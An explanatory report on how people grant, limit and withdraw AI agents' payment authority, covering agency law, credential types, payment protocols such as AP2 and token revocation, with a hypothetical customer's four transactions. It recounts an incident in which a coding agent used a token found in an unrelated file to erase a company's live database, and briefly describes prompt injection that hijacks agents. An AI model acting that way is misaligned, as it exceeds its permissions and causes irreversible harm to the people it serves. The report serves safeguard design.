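# Revoking an AI agent's authority, and who pays for what it does without permission

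## What an AI agent's authority consists of

An AI agent is software that takes actions on someone's behalf, such as making payments or accepting contract terms, with little or no approval of each step. It can book and pay for a family's day camp and zoo tickets, where an ordinary chatbot can only plan the outings. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, point out that this move from advice to action revives old questions about commerce at a distance: what makes a contract binding, what guarantees payment, and what happens after a mistaken purchase. They cite a February 2025 Washington Post article by Geoffrey Fowler, who let OpenAI's agent manage some of his affairs, during which it spent $31 on a dozen eggs.

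To buy eggs, an AI agent needs access to an account or a way to charge a card. Whoever provides this gives the agent both the practical ability to move money and, within limits, the legal permission to do so. Revoking one does not automatically revoke the other.

### The parties

The principal is the person or firm the agent acts for. The agent provider is the company that supplies the software and usually runs it. A counterparty is anyone who deals with the agent or acts on its instructions, such as a merchant that accepts an order or a bank that carries out a transfer. The agent presents a credential to gain access or to convince a counterparty to deal with it. The credential may be a password, a card number, a signed statement, or a token (a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password). The issuer creates the credential and can cancel it. A bank is often both issuer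 and counterparty, since it issues the login and carries out transfers made with it.

Perplexity, an AI company, offers a browser named Comet with a built-in Assistant that shops for the user. According to the court opinion quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser, sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, and receives instructions on how to navigate Amazon's site. The user sets the goal, Perplexity's servers work out the steps, and Amazon receives an order through the user's own account. Where the software runs can matter in court, and other providers run more of it on their own machines. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, as Wu notes in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, uses its own virtual computer.

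### Technical power and legal authority

An AI agent's technical power is whatever the surrounding systems let it do. A banking site that relies on a password, for example, gives account access to any person or program that enters the right one. The agent's legal authority depends on what the principal has permitted, or has led others to believe is permitted, and a password doesn't show what that is.

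An AI agent can have the power to do something without the authority to do it. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an incident in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent working in a test environment hit a problem with its credentials and decided on its own to fix it. The agent found a token for the company's cloud account in a file unrelated to its task, and used the token to erase the storage volume that held the live database. The token made the deletion possible, but its presence in a file was not an instruction to delete anything.

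An agent can also have authority without power, as when an assistant has clear instructions to renew an insurance policy but only an expired card to pay with. Spending limits show the difference most plainly. An instruction typed into a chat window, such as "spend at most $300 a month," limits the agent's authority, but the agent may still be able to spend more unless the provider, the bank or the card company enforces the limit.

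### Actual and apparent authority

The law of agency governs cases where one person, the agent, acts for another, the principal. In the United States it comes largely from court decisions. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out the main rules, and judges often cite it. An agent has actual authority for an act if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or shown to the agent, that the principal wants it done.

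Desai and Riedl illustrate this with an office errand. At 3 p.m., an employer hands an assistant a document that must reach a city 250 miles away by 9 the next morning. The employer says it is urgent but doesn't mention a carrier or a price. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have cost $100 and the postal service $75. The assistant probably had authority to choose FedEx, because a reasonable person with the same instructions could have thought the choice acceptable. Actual authority therefore covers much that the instructions don't spell out, and it is broader when the instructions are vaguer.

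Apparent authority exists when an outsider reasonably believes that someone may act for the principal, and that belief is based on something the principal said or did. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* recounts a 1917 case about Thomas Edison's record company, which hired singers to perform live beside its recordings so that audiences could compare the two. The company had told its hiring agent to promise payment only out of each recital's revenue. The agent promised payment without that condition, as was normal in the music business. The singers didn't know about the restriction and had no reason to suspect it, so the company had to honor terms it had never allowed.

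A second case in DeMott shows a limit of the doctrine. A man with no formal position at Recovery Express had an e-mail address at the firm's domain, and he used e-mail to start a purchase of scrap railcars. His check for about $115,757 bounced, and the seller sued Recovery Express and lost. The court reasoned that the address showed some connection with the firm but gave no sign that the man could commit the firm to buying railcars; otherwise, a night watchman with a company address could sign the president's contracts.

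The agent's own assurances do not create apparent authority either. Stern and Greenwood's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* gives the example of a bar manager who tells a distributor that she may order new products. Under the American Law Institute's wording, the distributor would also need something traceable to the owner, and the owner's decision to make her the manager would probably qualify. Similarly, an AI agent's statement that it may spend a customer's money proves little by itself. Supplying a card number or login is at least the customer's own act, though the railcar case leaves room to argue about how much such an act conveys.

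The law protects outsiders in this way because otherwise, as Desai and Riedl explain, principals could keep the profitable bargains their agents made and disown the rest, and nobody could safely deal with an agent. DeMott adds that the doctrine also helps outsiders when a principal has second thoughts, since the agent may have had permission that was given in private and that the outsider cannot prove. Apparent authority depends on what the outsider could reasonably believe, so it can continue after the agent's actual authority ends.

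Courts in Commonwealth countries use similar ideas and often say "ostensible" instead of "apparent" authority. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a principal there who wants to escape a deal typically argues that no agency ever existed or that the agent exceeded its authority. A principal who has revoked the authority can argue instead that it existed but had ended.

### Software as the user's tool, or its provider as the user's agent

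The word "agent" is misleading for an AI program. The American Law Institute defines agency as a relationship between two persons, in which one agrees to act on the other's behalf and under the other's control. A program cannot agree to anything in that sense. It also cannot own property or pay damages, so a user, developer, operator or other legal person must be responsible for what it does, according to a law firm's analysis reported in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can't Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026).

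The traditional view treats the program as an instrument of whoever uses it. DeMott compares it to a typewriter or a fax machine and concludes that agency law treats a malfunction, even one that neither its designer nor its user foresaw, like the failure of any other machine. An employer can escape liability for a wrong that an employee commits outside the scope of the job, but the user of a faulty program has no such defense. On this view, a spending cap is more like a setting on a device than an order to a subordinate.

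Statutes on electronic contracts support the same view. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, uses the term "electronic agents," but its official commentary describes them as tools. Under the Massachusetts version, in the Legislature's *Section 14*, two such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did. Stern and Greenwood consider it well settled that AI agents can make contracts for their users under the act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* says they "probably" can, which seems more accurate for software that can act in ways its user didn't specify. The rule that a contract can arise without human review also leaves open who must bear the cost when the program didn't follow its instructions.

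The other approach treats the company that runs the program as the agent. A provider is a legal person, so it can be an agent, and Wu argues that only the provider, never the code, can hold delegated authority and exceed it. Stern and Greenwood think a customer could make this case in court, and that the outcome would depend on, among other things, how the customer set up the software and what the terms of service provide. Winning would help the customer a great deal, because the provider would then owe the customer loyalty and have to stay within its actual authority and follow the customer's lawful instructions. Some providers already declare an agency relationship in their terms, while others have reason to avoid one because the duties are so demanding.

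US courts have used both approaches, in disputes that weren't about payments. In July 2024 a federal court in California let a job applicant, Derek Mobley, proceed with a claim that Workday was the "agent" of employers that used its software to screen applicants. According to the law firm Proskauer, the court found it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday and its tools their traditional job of rejecting candidates or advancing them to interviews. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers' Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) treats the ruling as a landmark. However, the court was deciding only whether the complaint could go forward under antidiscrimination law, and it did not find Workday liable.

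Two years later the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, leaned toward the tool view. Amazon had sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a lower court had barred Perplexity's Comet Assistant from Amazon's site. The appeals court lifted the ban on August 4, 2026. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's reasoning that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes," so the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. In September the court turned down a further request from Amazon, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

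The judges limited this holding to the word "access" in the statute. They said that almost no case law exists on who is liable for what AI agents do, and they expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other contexts, including tort claims (civil claims for wrongful harm). They also relied on the Assistant working through a browser on the user's own machine, so an agent that runs on its provider's computers might be treated differently. Eric Goldman, commenting below McCarthy's post, expects courts to look more closely at what providers do, and warns that at some undefined point the provider becomes the legally relevant actor. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) says that a person is responsible and that the challenge is to work out which one.

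Neither ruling decides whether a customer can recover a payment from a bank, a merchant or a provider. Firms that deploy software themselves have less room to dispute their responsibility for it. Desai and Riedl describe a case in which Air Canada's chatbot promised a passenger a discount that the airline did not offer. The airline denied that it was responsible for information the chatbot gave, but a Canadian tribunal rejected that defense in 2024.

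### Excess, hijacking and action after revocation

An agent exceeds its instructions when it still has authority but does more than the principal allowed, or does something else. For example, it might pay $400 when the limit was $300, or buy an item when the principal asked only for its price. The dispute is then about the scope of the agent's authority, which depends on what the principal said, how a reasonable agent would have understood it, and what the counterparty could see.

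Hijacking means that an outsider gains control of the agent or its credentials. The outsider might hide instructions in a web page that the agent then follows as if the principal had written them, or might steal a stored password. Any resulting payment serves the outsider, who has often disappeared with the money before anyone investigates.

In cases of action after revocation, the agent once had genuine authority, but the principal has since permanently withdrawn it. The agent may be doing exactly the kind of task it once had permission to do. The deciding factor is timing, in particular who knew of the withdrawal when the money moved.

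A single payment can fit more than one of these descriptions. An agent that overspends after its dismissal has exceeded its old limit and also acted without any authority, and the principal may have a separate argument for each.

### Maya's four transactions

Maya, a hypothetical bank customer, gives an AI assistant her online-banking login and a credit card number, and tells it to spend at most $300 a month. The login gives the assistant access to her whole account, with no spending limit built in to match her instruction.

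| | Time | Event | Amount | Whom Maya has told of the withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Monday 09:00 | The assistant sends a bank transfer | $400 | Nobody; she has not yet withdrawn its authority |
| | Monday 12:00 | Maya disconnects the assistant in its app | | The provider, through the app |
| B | Monday 12:30 | A queued job sends a transfer with the stored bank login | $250 | The provider |
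| | Monday 13:00 | Maya tells the bank | | The provider and the bank |
| C | Monday 15:00 | The bank lets a transfer through | $900 | The provider and the bank |
| D | Tuesday | A merchant ships an order charged to her credit card | $150 | The provider, the bank and, by e-mail, the merchant |

Transaction A was unauthorized only because of its amount, since the assistant still had authority to spend. Transaction B would have fitted under the monthly limit if A had not already used it up, and the money left the account half an hour before the bank was notified. Transaction C took place two hours after the bank was notified. Transaction D used a different credential, the card, and the merchant had Maya's e-mail before the goods went out. No outsider hijacked the assistant. The four transactions total $1,700.

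## Granting authority so that it can be withdrawn

Maya's assistant signs in to her bank with her username and password, so it has no separate credential that the bank could cancel. How a principal grants authority largely determines how quickly she can withdraw it and how much else stops working when she does.

### Four kinds of credential

| Credential | What the agent can do with it | Who can cancel it | What else cancelling disturbs |
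|---|---|---|---|
| Shared password | Usually everything the principal can do in the account | The principal, by changing it, or the bank, by locking the account | The principal's own sign-in, and every other app that uses the password |
| Scoped access token | Only the types of action the principal approved, such as viewing balances | The principal, usually in the bank's settings, or the bank | Normally nothing outside that agent's access |
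| Dedicated virtual card or payment token | Make card payments, often up to a set limit | The principal, through the card issuer or wallet, or the issuer itself | Any subscription or order that uses the same number |
| Signed mandate | Buy what the mandate describes, within its limits on price and time | Depends on the scheme, and sometimes only the agent's own app offers a way | Normally only that purchase |

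Scoped access tokens usually rely on OAuth, the standard behind most "connect your account" buttons. The agent's app sends the user to the bank's site, where she signs in and approves a list of permissions, called scopes. The bank then gives the app an access token, so the agent never sees her password. Access tokens often last only minutes or hours. The app may also hold a refresh token, which it uses to get a new access token when the old one expires. If the user withdraws her approval, the bank stops issuing new access tokens, but one it has already issued may keep working until it expires.

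Scopes tend to be broad. A bank might offer one scope for viewing an account and another for making payments, with no way to cap payments at $300 a month. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) agrees with earlier researchers that OAuth is too coarse for agents that start up, act quickly and disappear.

A virtual card is an extra card number that draws on an existing account. A payment token is similar, but the card network issues it as a substitute for the real number and can tie it to one device, merchant or agent. Visa, for instance, lets companies set up agent-specific tokens. The issuer or the network enforces any spending limit on these numbers, so the limit holds even if the agent misreads its instructions. The limit doesn't cover money the agent can move in other ways, such as with a bank login.

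A mandate is a signed electronic statement of what the agent may buy. Unlike a card number, it shows a merchant or wallet the principal's instructions. The agent still needs a means of payment, so mandates and payment tokens are usually used together.

Maya could have given the assistant view-only access to her bank account and a virtual card with a $300 monthly limit. Transactions A, B and C were bank transfers, so none of them could have gone through. If the assistant had tried to put A's $400 on the card instead, the issuer would have declined it. At noon on Monday she could have cancelled the virtual card and kept her own login and her main credit card. The only charge she might still have faced was the $150 for order D, if the issuer had already approved it.

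### A purchase under Google's protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, which replace passwords. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides a purchase among several roles. A shopping agent finds the product and places the order. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, holds the payment details. A "trusted surface", a screen that runs on conventional software with no language model, shows the user what she is about to approve. The merchant and its payment processor complete the sale.

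The user gives approval through two mandates. The checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers the money and goes to the wallet, the card network and the processor. Each mandate is "open" while it only sets conditions and "closed" once it refers to one particular order at one price.

The sample mandates in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* are for a pair of limited-edition sneakers. The user wants the agent to buy them while she is away, and the purchase runs as follows:

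1. The agent drafts open mandates that specify the shoe, the shop and a maximum of $200.
2. The trusted surface displays the drafts. The user confirms them, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs them. They include a public key that belongs to the agent, so no other agent can use them, and they expire after one hour.
3. The agent fills a cart, and the shop returns a signed checkout for $199.
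4. The agent writes closed mandates for this order and signs them with its private key. Both contain a hash, a short code computed from the contents of the checkout, which ties them to this order and no other.
5. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the wallet. The wallet checks the signatures and the limits, then issues a payment token.
6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the shop. The shop checks that the order meets the user's conditions and starts the payment.
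7. The payment processor checks that the token matches the order. The processor and the shop then send back signed receipts.

If the user is present, she approves the finished cart directly, so open mandates are unnecessary. If she is absent and the merchant is unsure what she wants, the merchant can bring her back to confirm.

The best time to cancel is after step 2 and before step 5, when the agent holds a signed mandate but has not used it. AP2 defines no message for cancelling the mandate. The checks in steps 5 to 7 cover signatures, hashes and limits, and don't require the wallet or the shop to find out whether the user has changed her mind. Under the protocol's implementation guidance, the shopping agent should let users manage their active mandates. Managing them through an outside wallet or screen is beyond the specification's scope.

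This arrangement makes the user depend on the agent she is trying to dismiss. AP2's documentation classifies every agent as a potential attacker, on the assumption that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which hidden text redirects a model. A careful provider could put the cancel button in a part of its app that the model can't reach, but the user would still have to trust that provider. Wallets and card networks may also invalidate payment tokens they have already issued. The documentation mentions this as a defense against an agent that uses one mandate for several orders, but doesn't give users a way to request it.

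BIAN, a banking standards body that promotes its own addition to AP2, makes two criticisms of AP2 version 0.1 in its *Agent Governance Protocol*. An agent on a payment processor's approved list could buy anything for any amount, and removing it from the list required a manual update at every processor. Version 0.2 largely fixes the first problem, since mandates can now restrict the goods, the merchants and the price. It does much less about revocation, where its main remedy is to keep mandates short-lived. The specification recommends the earliest expiry that still lets the agent finish its task.

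### How other payment schemes handle cancellation

Visa specifies in the most detail how to cancel an agent's authority. Its Intelligent Commerce program requires companies that run agents to register, and links each payment to an instruction the consumer has approved. One sample instruction in Visa Acceptance Solutions' *Intelligent Commerce* is to find men's black running shoes in size 10.5, with a purchase limit of $150. According to Visa's *Security and Trust*, the network checks each agent's purchases against such limits in real time.

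Visa has a cancel command, which it marks as a pilot. Visa Acceptance Solutions' *Cancel a Purchase Intent* requires the request to identify the instruction and include details of the device and the result of an identity check on the consumer, which is a passkey in the sample. The check prevents a stranger from cancelling her orders, but it also adds a step in an emergency. According to the documentation of CyberSource, Visa's payment-processing subsidiary, the agent sends the command when the consumer abandons a purchase before the payment credentials have been used. The command therefore suits a consumer who changes her mind about a single purchase and whose agent still follows instructions.

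To revoke the agent's authority altogether, the consumer would have to get its card token removed. Visa has separate functions for managing tokens. Basis Theory connects agents to the card networks, and its documentation, *Agentic Credentials for Purchases*, lists removing an enrolled card as a feature that developers can offer consumers.

On March 5, 2026, Mastercard introduced Verifiable Intent, an open-source framework for showing what a consumer authorized, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions*. Google co-developed it, and it is compatible with AP2. When the consumer is present, the framework confirms that she approved the cart. When she is absent, it gives the merchant enough information to decide whether to ask her again, as The Paypers' *Mastercard introduces Verifiable Intent co-developed with Google* explains. Neither function withdraws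 an approval. The signed record still looks genuine after she changes her mind, so she would have to rely on the expiry date or ask her card issuer to block the agent's token.

OpenAI and the payment company Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025, for purchases inside ChatGPT. It relies on narrow payment tokens, such as Stripe's "shared payment token", which works only for one seller, up to a maximum amount and until a set time. The protocol includes a command to cancel an incomplete checkout, and Stripe lets the company that issued a token revoke it. As with Visa's command, the consumer has to go through the agent's provider. If the provider does nothing, the most she can lose on that token is its maximum amount.

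All these designs work best for single purchases. Standing permissions are harder to handle. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a consumer who lets an agent spend up to $300 a month on groceries. A first purchase of $70 is within the limit, and the next two may be as well. A fourth could exceed it even though the credential is still valid and the merchant, which can't see what the agent has spent elsewhere, has done nothing wrong.

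EMVCo, the body that maintains the technical standards for chip cards, has drafted a response called Intent Services. It would let banks, merchants and networks register, look up and update a consumer's instructions in a shared layer before, during and after a payment. Participants could keep a running total there, and it would be an obvious place to record a withdrawal of authority. The framework is still a draft, and the existing schemes are only starting to connect. In September 2026 a Mastercard executive told Electronic Payments International that interoperability between the systems for recognizing agents was "essential." Until those systems connect, a consumer who uses several of them may have to cancel an agent's authority in each one.

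### Authenticated delegation and "delegation rights"

Before any of these payment schemes appeared, *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, January 2025) proposed a more general design. It would extend OAuth and OpenID Connect, a related standard for signing in, so that an agent presents three linked tokens. The first identifies the user, the second identifies the agent, and the third, a delegation token, connects the two and states what the agent may do and for how long. A bank could then trace a request to a responsible person and check that it was something she had permitted. Because the delegation token is separate from the one that identifies her, she could withdraw it and keep her account. The paper also suggested translating plain-language instructions into access rules that software can enforce and the user can review.

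AP2 applies a similar idea to payments: the user signs the conditions and the agent signs the order. The agent provider can also sign for the user after obtaining her consent on a trusted surface. That is simpler to set up, but every merchant must then decide which providers to trust.

In October 2026, Ramil and colleagues proposed a framework in which an agent's credential includes its name, a fingerprint of the underlying model and a record of how the agent behaves, so that nobody can swap in another model unnoticed. The framework's delegation layer ties the agent's actions to a human for a limited time, partly to stop the agent from acting after that time runs out. Someone who wants to withdraw authority sooner would need a registry of cancelled credentials, which Ramil and colleagues expect a blockchain to hold, and counterparties would have to check it.

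*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) considers who should decide whether people may use agents in their online accounts. Its economic model compares three arrangements. If the platform can ban agents whenever it likes, users and providers invest too little in making agents work well. If users have an unconditional right to bring in agents, providers don't bear the full cost of the harm they cause and spend too little on safety. Zhang and Xu favor the third arrangement, in which a platform may not reject a certified agent merely because it is automated.

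The user's permission would also have to meet four tests:

- It is explicit if she knows which agent she is authorizing, what data it will see, how long its access lasts, and which actions need separate confirmation.
- It is granular if she can allow one task without allowing another, such as comparing prices but not paying.
- It is task-specific if permission for one job can't grow into a general license to act in the account.
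- It is revocable if she can dismiss the agent and keep the account.

Zhang and Xu argue that revocation should invalidate the agent's active credentials, stop its pending jobs and, where data rules apply, trigger deletion of the data it has collected. The disconnect button in Maya's app would fail this test, since a queued job sent $250 half an hour after she pressed it. A shared password is neither granular nor task-specific. An AP2 mandate does well on both but is weak on revocability, because the specification leaves cancellation to the agent's side.

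The paper presents these tests as design principles, not as results of its model, and no law yet imposes them in this form. It also suggests that the provider should be primarily responsible if its agent ignored a revocation, the platform if it turned away an agent with valid permission, and the user if she knowingly overrode a warning.

### Putting a ceiling on the loss

A principal can estimate in advance how much an agent might spend after something goes wrong:

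**maximum loss = the smaller of C and r × (n + a + p), plus K**

C is what remains of an enforced spending cap, and r is the fastest rate at which the agent can spend. The principal takes time n to notice the problem and then time a to act. The propagation time, p, is how long counterparties go on accepting the old credential. K is the sum already committed, such as the price of an order that a merchant has accepted but not yet charged for.

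Suppose an agent can spend $40 a minute, its principal needs 30 minutes to notice a problem and 5 to act, and merchants accept the agent's token until it expires. In the worst case, the agent renewed the token just before the principal cancelled its authority, so the propagation time equals the token's full life. A 60-minute token then allows 95 minutes of spending, or $3,800, while a 5-minute token allows 40 minutes, or $1,600. If a spending cap has $500 left, the loss is at most $500 with either token. Any sums already committed add to these losses.

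Shortening the token's lifetime further would achieve little. Even if every merchant refused the token immediately, the agent would still have had 35 minutes to spend $1,400. The principal would gain more from an instant alert for each payment. If alerts reduced the time to notice from 30 minutes to 2, the agent could spend only $480 with the 5-minute token, slightly less than the cap allows.

The time-based part of the estimate works for an agent that makes many small payments, but it is of little use when a single payment can be large. Maya's assistant could have emptied her account with one transfer. For an agent with a full bank login, then, r has no useful upper limit, and only a cap can restrict the loss.

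An enforced cap also has to apply to total spending. A limit of $50 per payment doesn't stop an agent from making a hundred payments. AP2 has a "budget" condition for repeated purchases, but it works only if someone adds up everything the agent has spent under the mandate. Even the $200 limit on the sneakers applies to each order. The agent isn't supposed to place several orders on one mandate, and wallets and networks may reject the extra orders but don't have to. Monthly caps reset, so an agent that goes wrong on the evening of the 31st may be able to spend two months' allowance.

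A cap on one credential doesn't restrict another. If Maya's bank had enforced her $300 limit, it would have refused A, which was for $400. B would then have gone through for $250, and the bank would have refused C. D, the $150 card order, would still have gone through because the bank wouldn't have counted it, bringing the total to $400 instead of $1,700. A single cap over both the bank account and the card would have blocked D as well and left her with $250 to dispute.

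### What the protection costs in convenience

A spending cap sometimes blocks a payment the principal wants. An annual insurance premium may be several times her usual monthly spending, and if she is traveling when the payment fails, the policy may lapse. She can raise the cap for that one payment, or set it high enough for the largest bill she expects and accept the risk of a larger loss all year.

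A short expiry inconveniences users more when it applies to a mandate than to an access token. An app can renew a 5-minute access token in the background without the user noticing, although this creates more traffic for the issuer and more failures when its systems are down. But the user has to approve each new mandate. One of the examples in AP2's documentation is an instruction to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100, which could take weeks. With a one-hour mandate, the user would have to renew her approval so often that she would save little effort over watching the price herself.

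Requiring the user to approve each payment gives them the most control, but the agent then can't pay for anything while they are asleep or in a meeting. Users who get many requests may also start approving them without reading them. Many consumers still seem to want a say over payments. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports survey results in which 56% of respondents would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorize payments.

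A sensible compromise is to require approval only for large or irreversible payments. Zhang and Xu recommend extra confirmation for irreversible transfers. If Maya's bank had asked her to approve every transfer over $200, she could have refused A, B and C. The request for B would have come half an hour after she disconnected the assistant and shown her that it was still running.

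## Freezing an agent: what to shut off, in what order and how fast

Maya pressed "disconnect" at noon on Monday, and half an hour later her assistant moved $250 out of her account. Pressing the button notified the provider but not the bank, which kept accepting the stored login.

The effect of a disconnect button depends on the credential the agent uses. If the agent uses OAuth tokens, its app can cancel them through the standard request that Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013) defined in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*. The app sends the token to the issuer, which checks that the token belongs to that app and then cancels it. If the app removes the bank from its list of connections without sending this request, the token still works. If the customer shared a password instead, there is no token to cancel. The bank may not know that an outside company has the password, and the company can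 keep using it until the customer changes it. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, also warn that delayed operations can outlive the approvals behind them.

Disconnecting takes only a few seconds and is worth doing alongside the steps below, because a well-run provider will then at least start no new tasks.

### The first hour

The principal should deal first with losses that are hard to reverse. She may never get a transfer back, whereas an open session does harm only if the agent uses it. The first step is a freeze. She doesn't need proof that anything is wrong to impose one, because she can lift it after a false alarm. She should work from a device the agent can't control, since an agent built into her browser might see a new password as she types it.

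1. Stop the money. She locks every card the agent can use and sets the bank's transfer limit to zero, if the bank offers that. Both usually take a minute or two in an app.
2. Tell the bank by phone and keep proof of the time. She names the agent, says that its permission has ended, and asks the bank to block further transfers. She writes down the time, the employee's name and any reference number, then repeats the message through the bank's secure inbox, which creates a dated record. Payment rules in the US, the UK and the EU can treat a payment differently once the bank knows.
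3. Change shared passwords and end open sessions. If the agent can read her e-mail, she starts there, because other services send their reset codes to that address. She also chooses "sign out of all devices", since a session that is already open may survive a new password.
4. Revoke tokens at the issuer. Banks, e-mail services and wallets usually list connected apps in their security settings. Removing the agent there doesn't depend on its provider's cooperation.
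5. Disable signing keys. If the agent can sign mandates or contracts, she asks whoever registered its key to mark the key as revoked. A signature made after the withdrawal otherwise looks as good as one made before it.
6. Notify merchants and others. She begins with orders that haven't shipped, then contacts anyone who is used to dealing with the agent, such as a landlord or an insurer. They may otherwise reasonably believe that it still acts for her.
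7. Test that the old credentials fail, and test again later.

The order changes if the agent has the bank login, as Maya's does. Card locks and transfer limits are settings in the online account, so the agent may be able to reverse them by signing in as her. Some banks run an extra check before raising a limit, but a customer can't count on that. Maya should call the bank first, ask it to suspend all online access, and change her password during the call. If she had done this at noon, transfer B would probably have failed. Transfer C would still have depended on the bank acting on what she told it.

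An agent that has only its own virtual card is much easier to stop. Its principal can delete the card, cancel any open orders and check that a new charge fails.

### Locked and replaced cards

A card lock normally blocks new purchases, but many US issuers still let through charges that a merchant marks as recurring, such as subscriptions. A lock also doesn't undo an approval the issuer has already given. A merchant may get approval when it takes an order and collect the money when it ships the goods, so locking the card on Monday might not have stopped order D on Tuesday.

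Replacing the card may not stop the agent from spending. Visa and Mastercard run updater services that let issuers pass a customer's new card number and expiry date to merchants that have the old card on file. These services keep subscriptions from lapsing when a card expires or is lost, but they can also restore the payment method in a shop account that the agent still uses. Payment tokens can have the same effect, because the network can link an existing token to the new card without any action by the merchant.

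When the principal orders a replacement card, she should ask the issuer to keep the new number out of the updater service and to delete the payment tokens linked to the old card. She should also remove the saved card from her account at each shop the agent used. She can give the new number herself to any merchant whose subscription she wants to keep.

### Checking that the old credentials fail

A confirmation message is weak evidence that a revocation has worked. Under the OAuth standard, the issuer returns the same success code whether it has cancelled a working token or received one that was already invalid. An app that submits the wrong token could therefore report success while the right one stays active.

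Even a genuine notice may not reach every system that has to act on it. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested this with two servers that received revocation notices and passed them to eight gateways, the checkpoints that allow or refuse an agent's requests. They cut the link between one server and its four gateways. Of the test's 225 requests, 112 went to the four cut-off gateways, which let them all through even though both servers had acknowledged and stored the notice. The result was the same in all 30 rounds, and in 30 more on a second set of machines. Once the researchers restored the link, every request failed.

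The researchers had fixed in advance how many requests each gateway would receive, so the 50% figure doesn't measure how often revocations fail in practice. They also ran a test in which an AI agent chose its own next steps. When revocation worked, the gateways refused all 31 of the agent's later calls. When the notice got stuck on the way, the gateways allowed 344 calls, which made 145 changes to files and databases.

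Liu and colleagues would call a revocation complete only when every gateway has confirmed that it is refusing the agent and nobody has observed further effects for a set period. Even then, the result covers only the listed gateways and the observation period.

A consumer can test the shutoff more simply by trying the old password from another device, attempting a small purchase with the old card number, and asking the agent to find a transaction from the last few minutes. Asking for the balance is less useful because the app may show a saved one. She should refuse any prompt to reconnect, since accepting could restore the agent's access. Because some counterparties learn of a revocation late, she should repeat the tests after an hour and again the next day.

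### How long each switch takes

Propagation time depends mainly on how a counterparty finds out that a credential is no longer good.

| Switch | How the counterparty finds out | Delay after revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Token revocation | It may not, unless it checks with the issuer | Almost none at the issuer; elsewhere, up to the token's remaining life |
| Status check at each use | It asks the issuer | Almost none, or as long as it saves the last answer |
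| Short-lived token | It sees that the token has expired | Up to the token's full life, often an hour |
| Published status list | It downloads a new list | Minutes to a day, depending on the settings |
| Pushed security signal | The issuer sends it a message | Often seconds, but up to 15 minutes in Microsoft's system |

Token revocation works fastest when the token is only a reference number, because the bank or merchant has to look it up with the issuer every time and a cancelled number fails at once. Self-contained tokens carry the permissions and the issuer's signature, so a counterparty can accept them without checking with anyone. Lodderstedt and colleagues require issuers to support cancelling refresh tokens but only recommend it for access tokens, which is one reason an agent's current token can keep working after a revocation.

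*OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) standardized how a counterparty checks a token's status. The counterparty sends the token to the issuer, which replies whether the token is active and may add what it permits. The counterparty may store and reuse the reply to save time, but this can delay it from learning that the token has been revoked.

Suppose a merchant stores each reply for 15 minutes. An agent places an order at 12:50, the merchant checks the agent's token, and the issuer replies that the token is active. The principal revokes the token at 12:52. The merchant relies on the stored reply until 13:05, so the agent can keep ordering for another 13 minutes. At $40 a minute, the rate in the earlier example, it could spend $520. If the merchant had checked just before the revocation, the agent could have kept ordering for about 15 minutes and spent about $600. If the token was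 due to expire at 13:00, the merchant would have had to stop relying on the reply then, because Richer forbids using a stored reply after the token's stated expiry.

A merchant that hasn't checked the token in the previous 15 minutes has no stored reply and must ask the issuer, so the delay matters most when an agent is already making a run of purchases. Merchants can avoid the delay by not storing replies at all, which Richer allows for highly sensitive services, but every order then depends on the issuer's systems being up. A merchant could reasonably store replies for small orders and ask again before accepting a large one.

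Signing keys need the same kind of check. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes that a counterparty confirm that the agent's credential exists and hasn't been revoked before examining the signature and the mandate. The proposed credential also includes a counter that must rise with each use. If it doesn't, someone may have copied the key, so the system automatically revokes the credential.

Short-lived tokens expire without a revocation message, but there are practical limits to how short their lifetimes can be. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* gives one hour as the default for its business services. The company tried shorter lifetimes and found that they made its services less reliable and less pleasant to use without eliminating the risk. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends limiting the number of operations instead, because an agent can do a great deal in an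 hour. An agent whose credential covers three payments can make at most three, however late the revocation arrives. For agents that create other agents, *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes an earlier design in which the lower agent's credential expires unless the agent above it keeps proving that it is still running.

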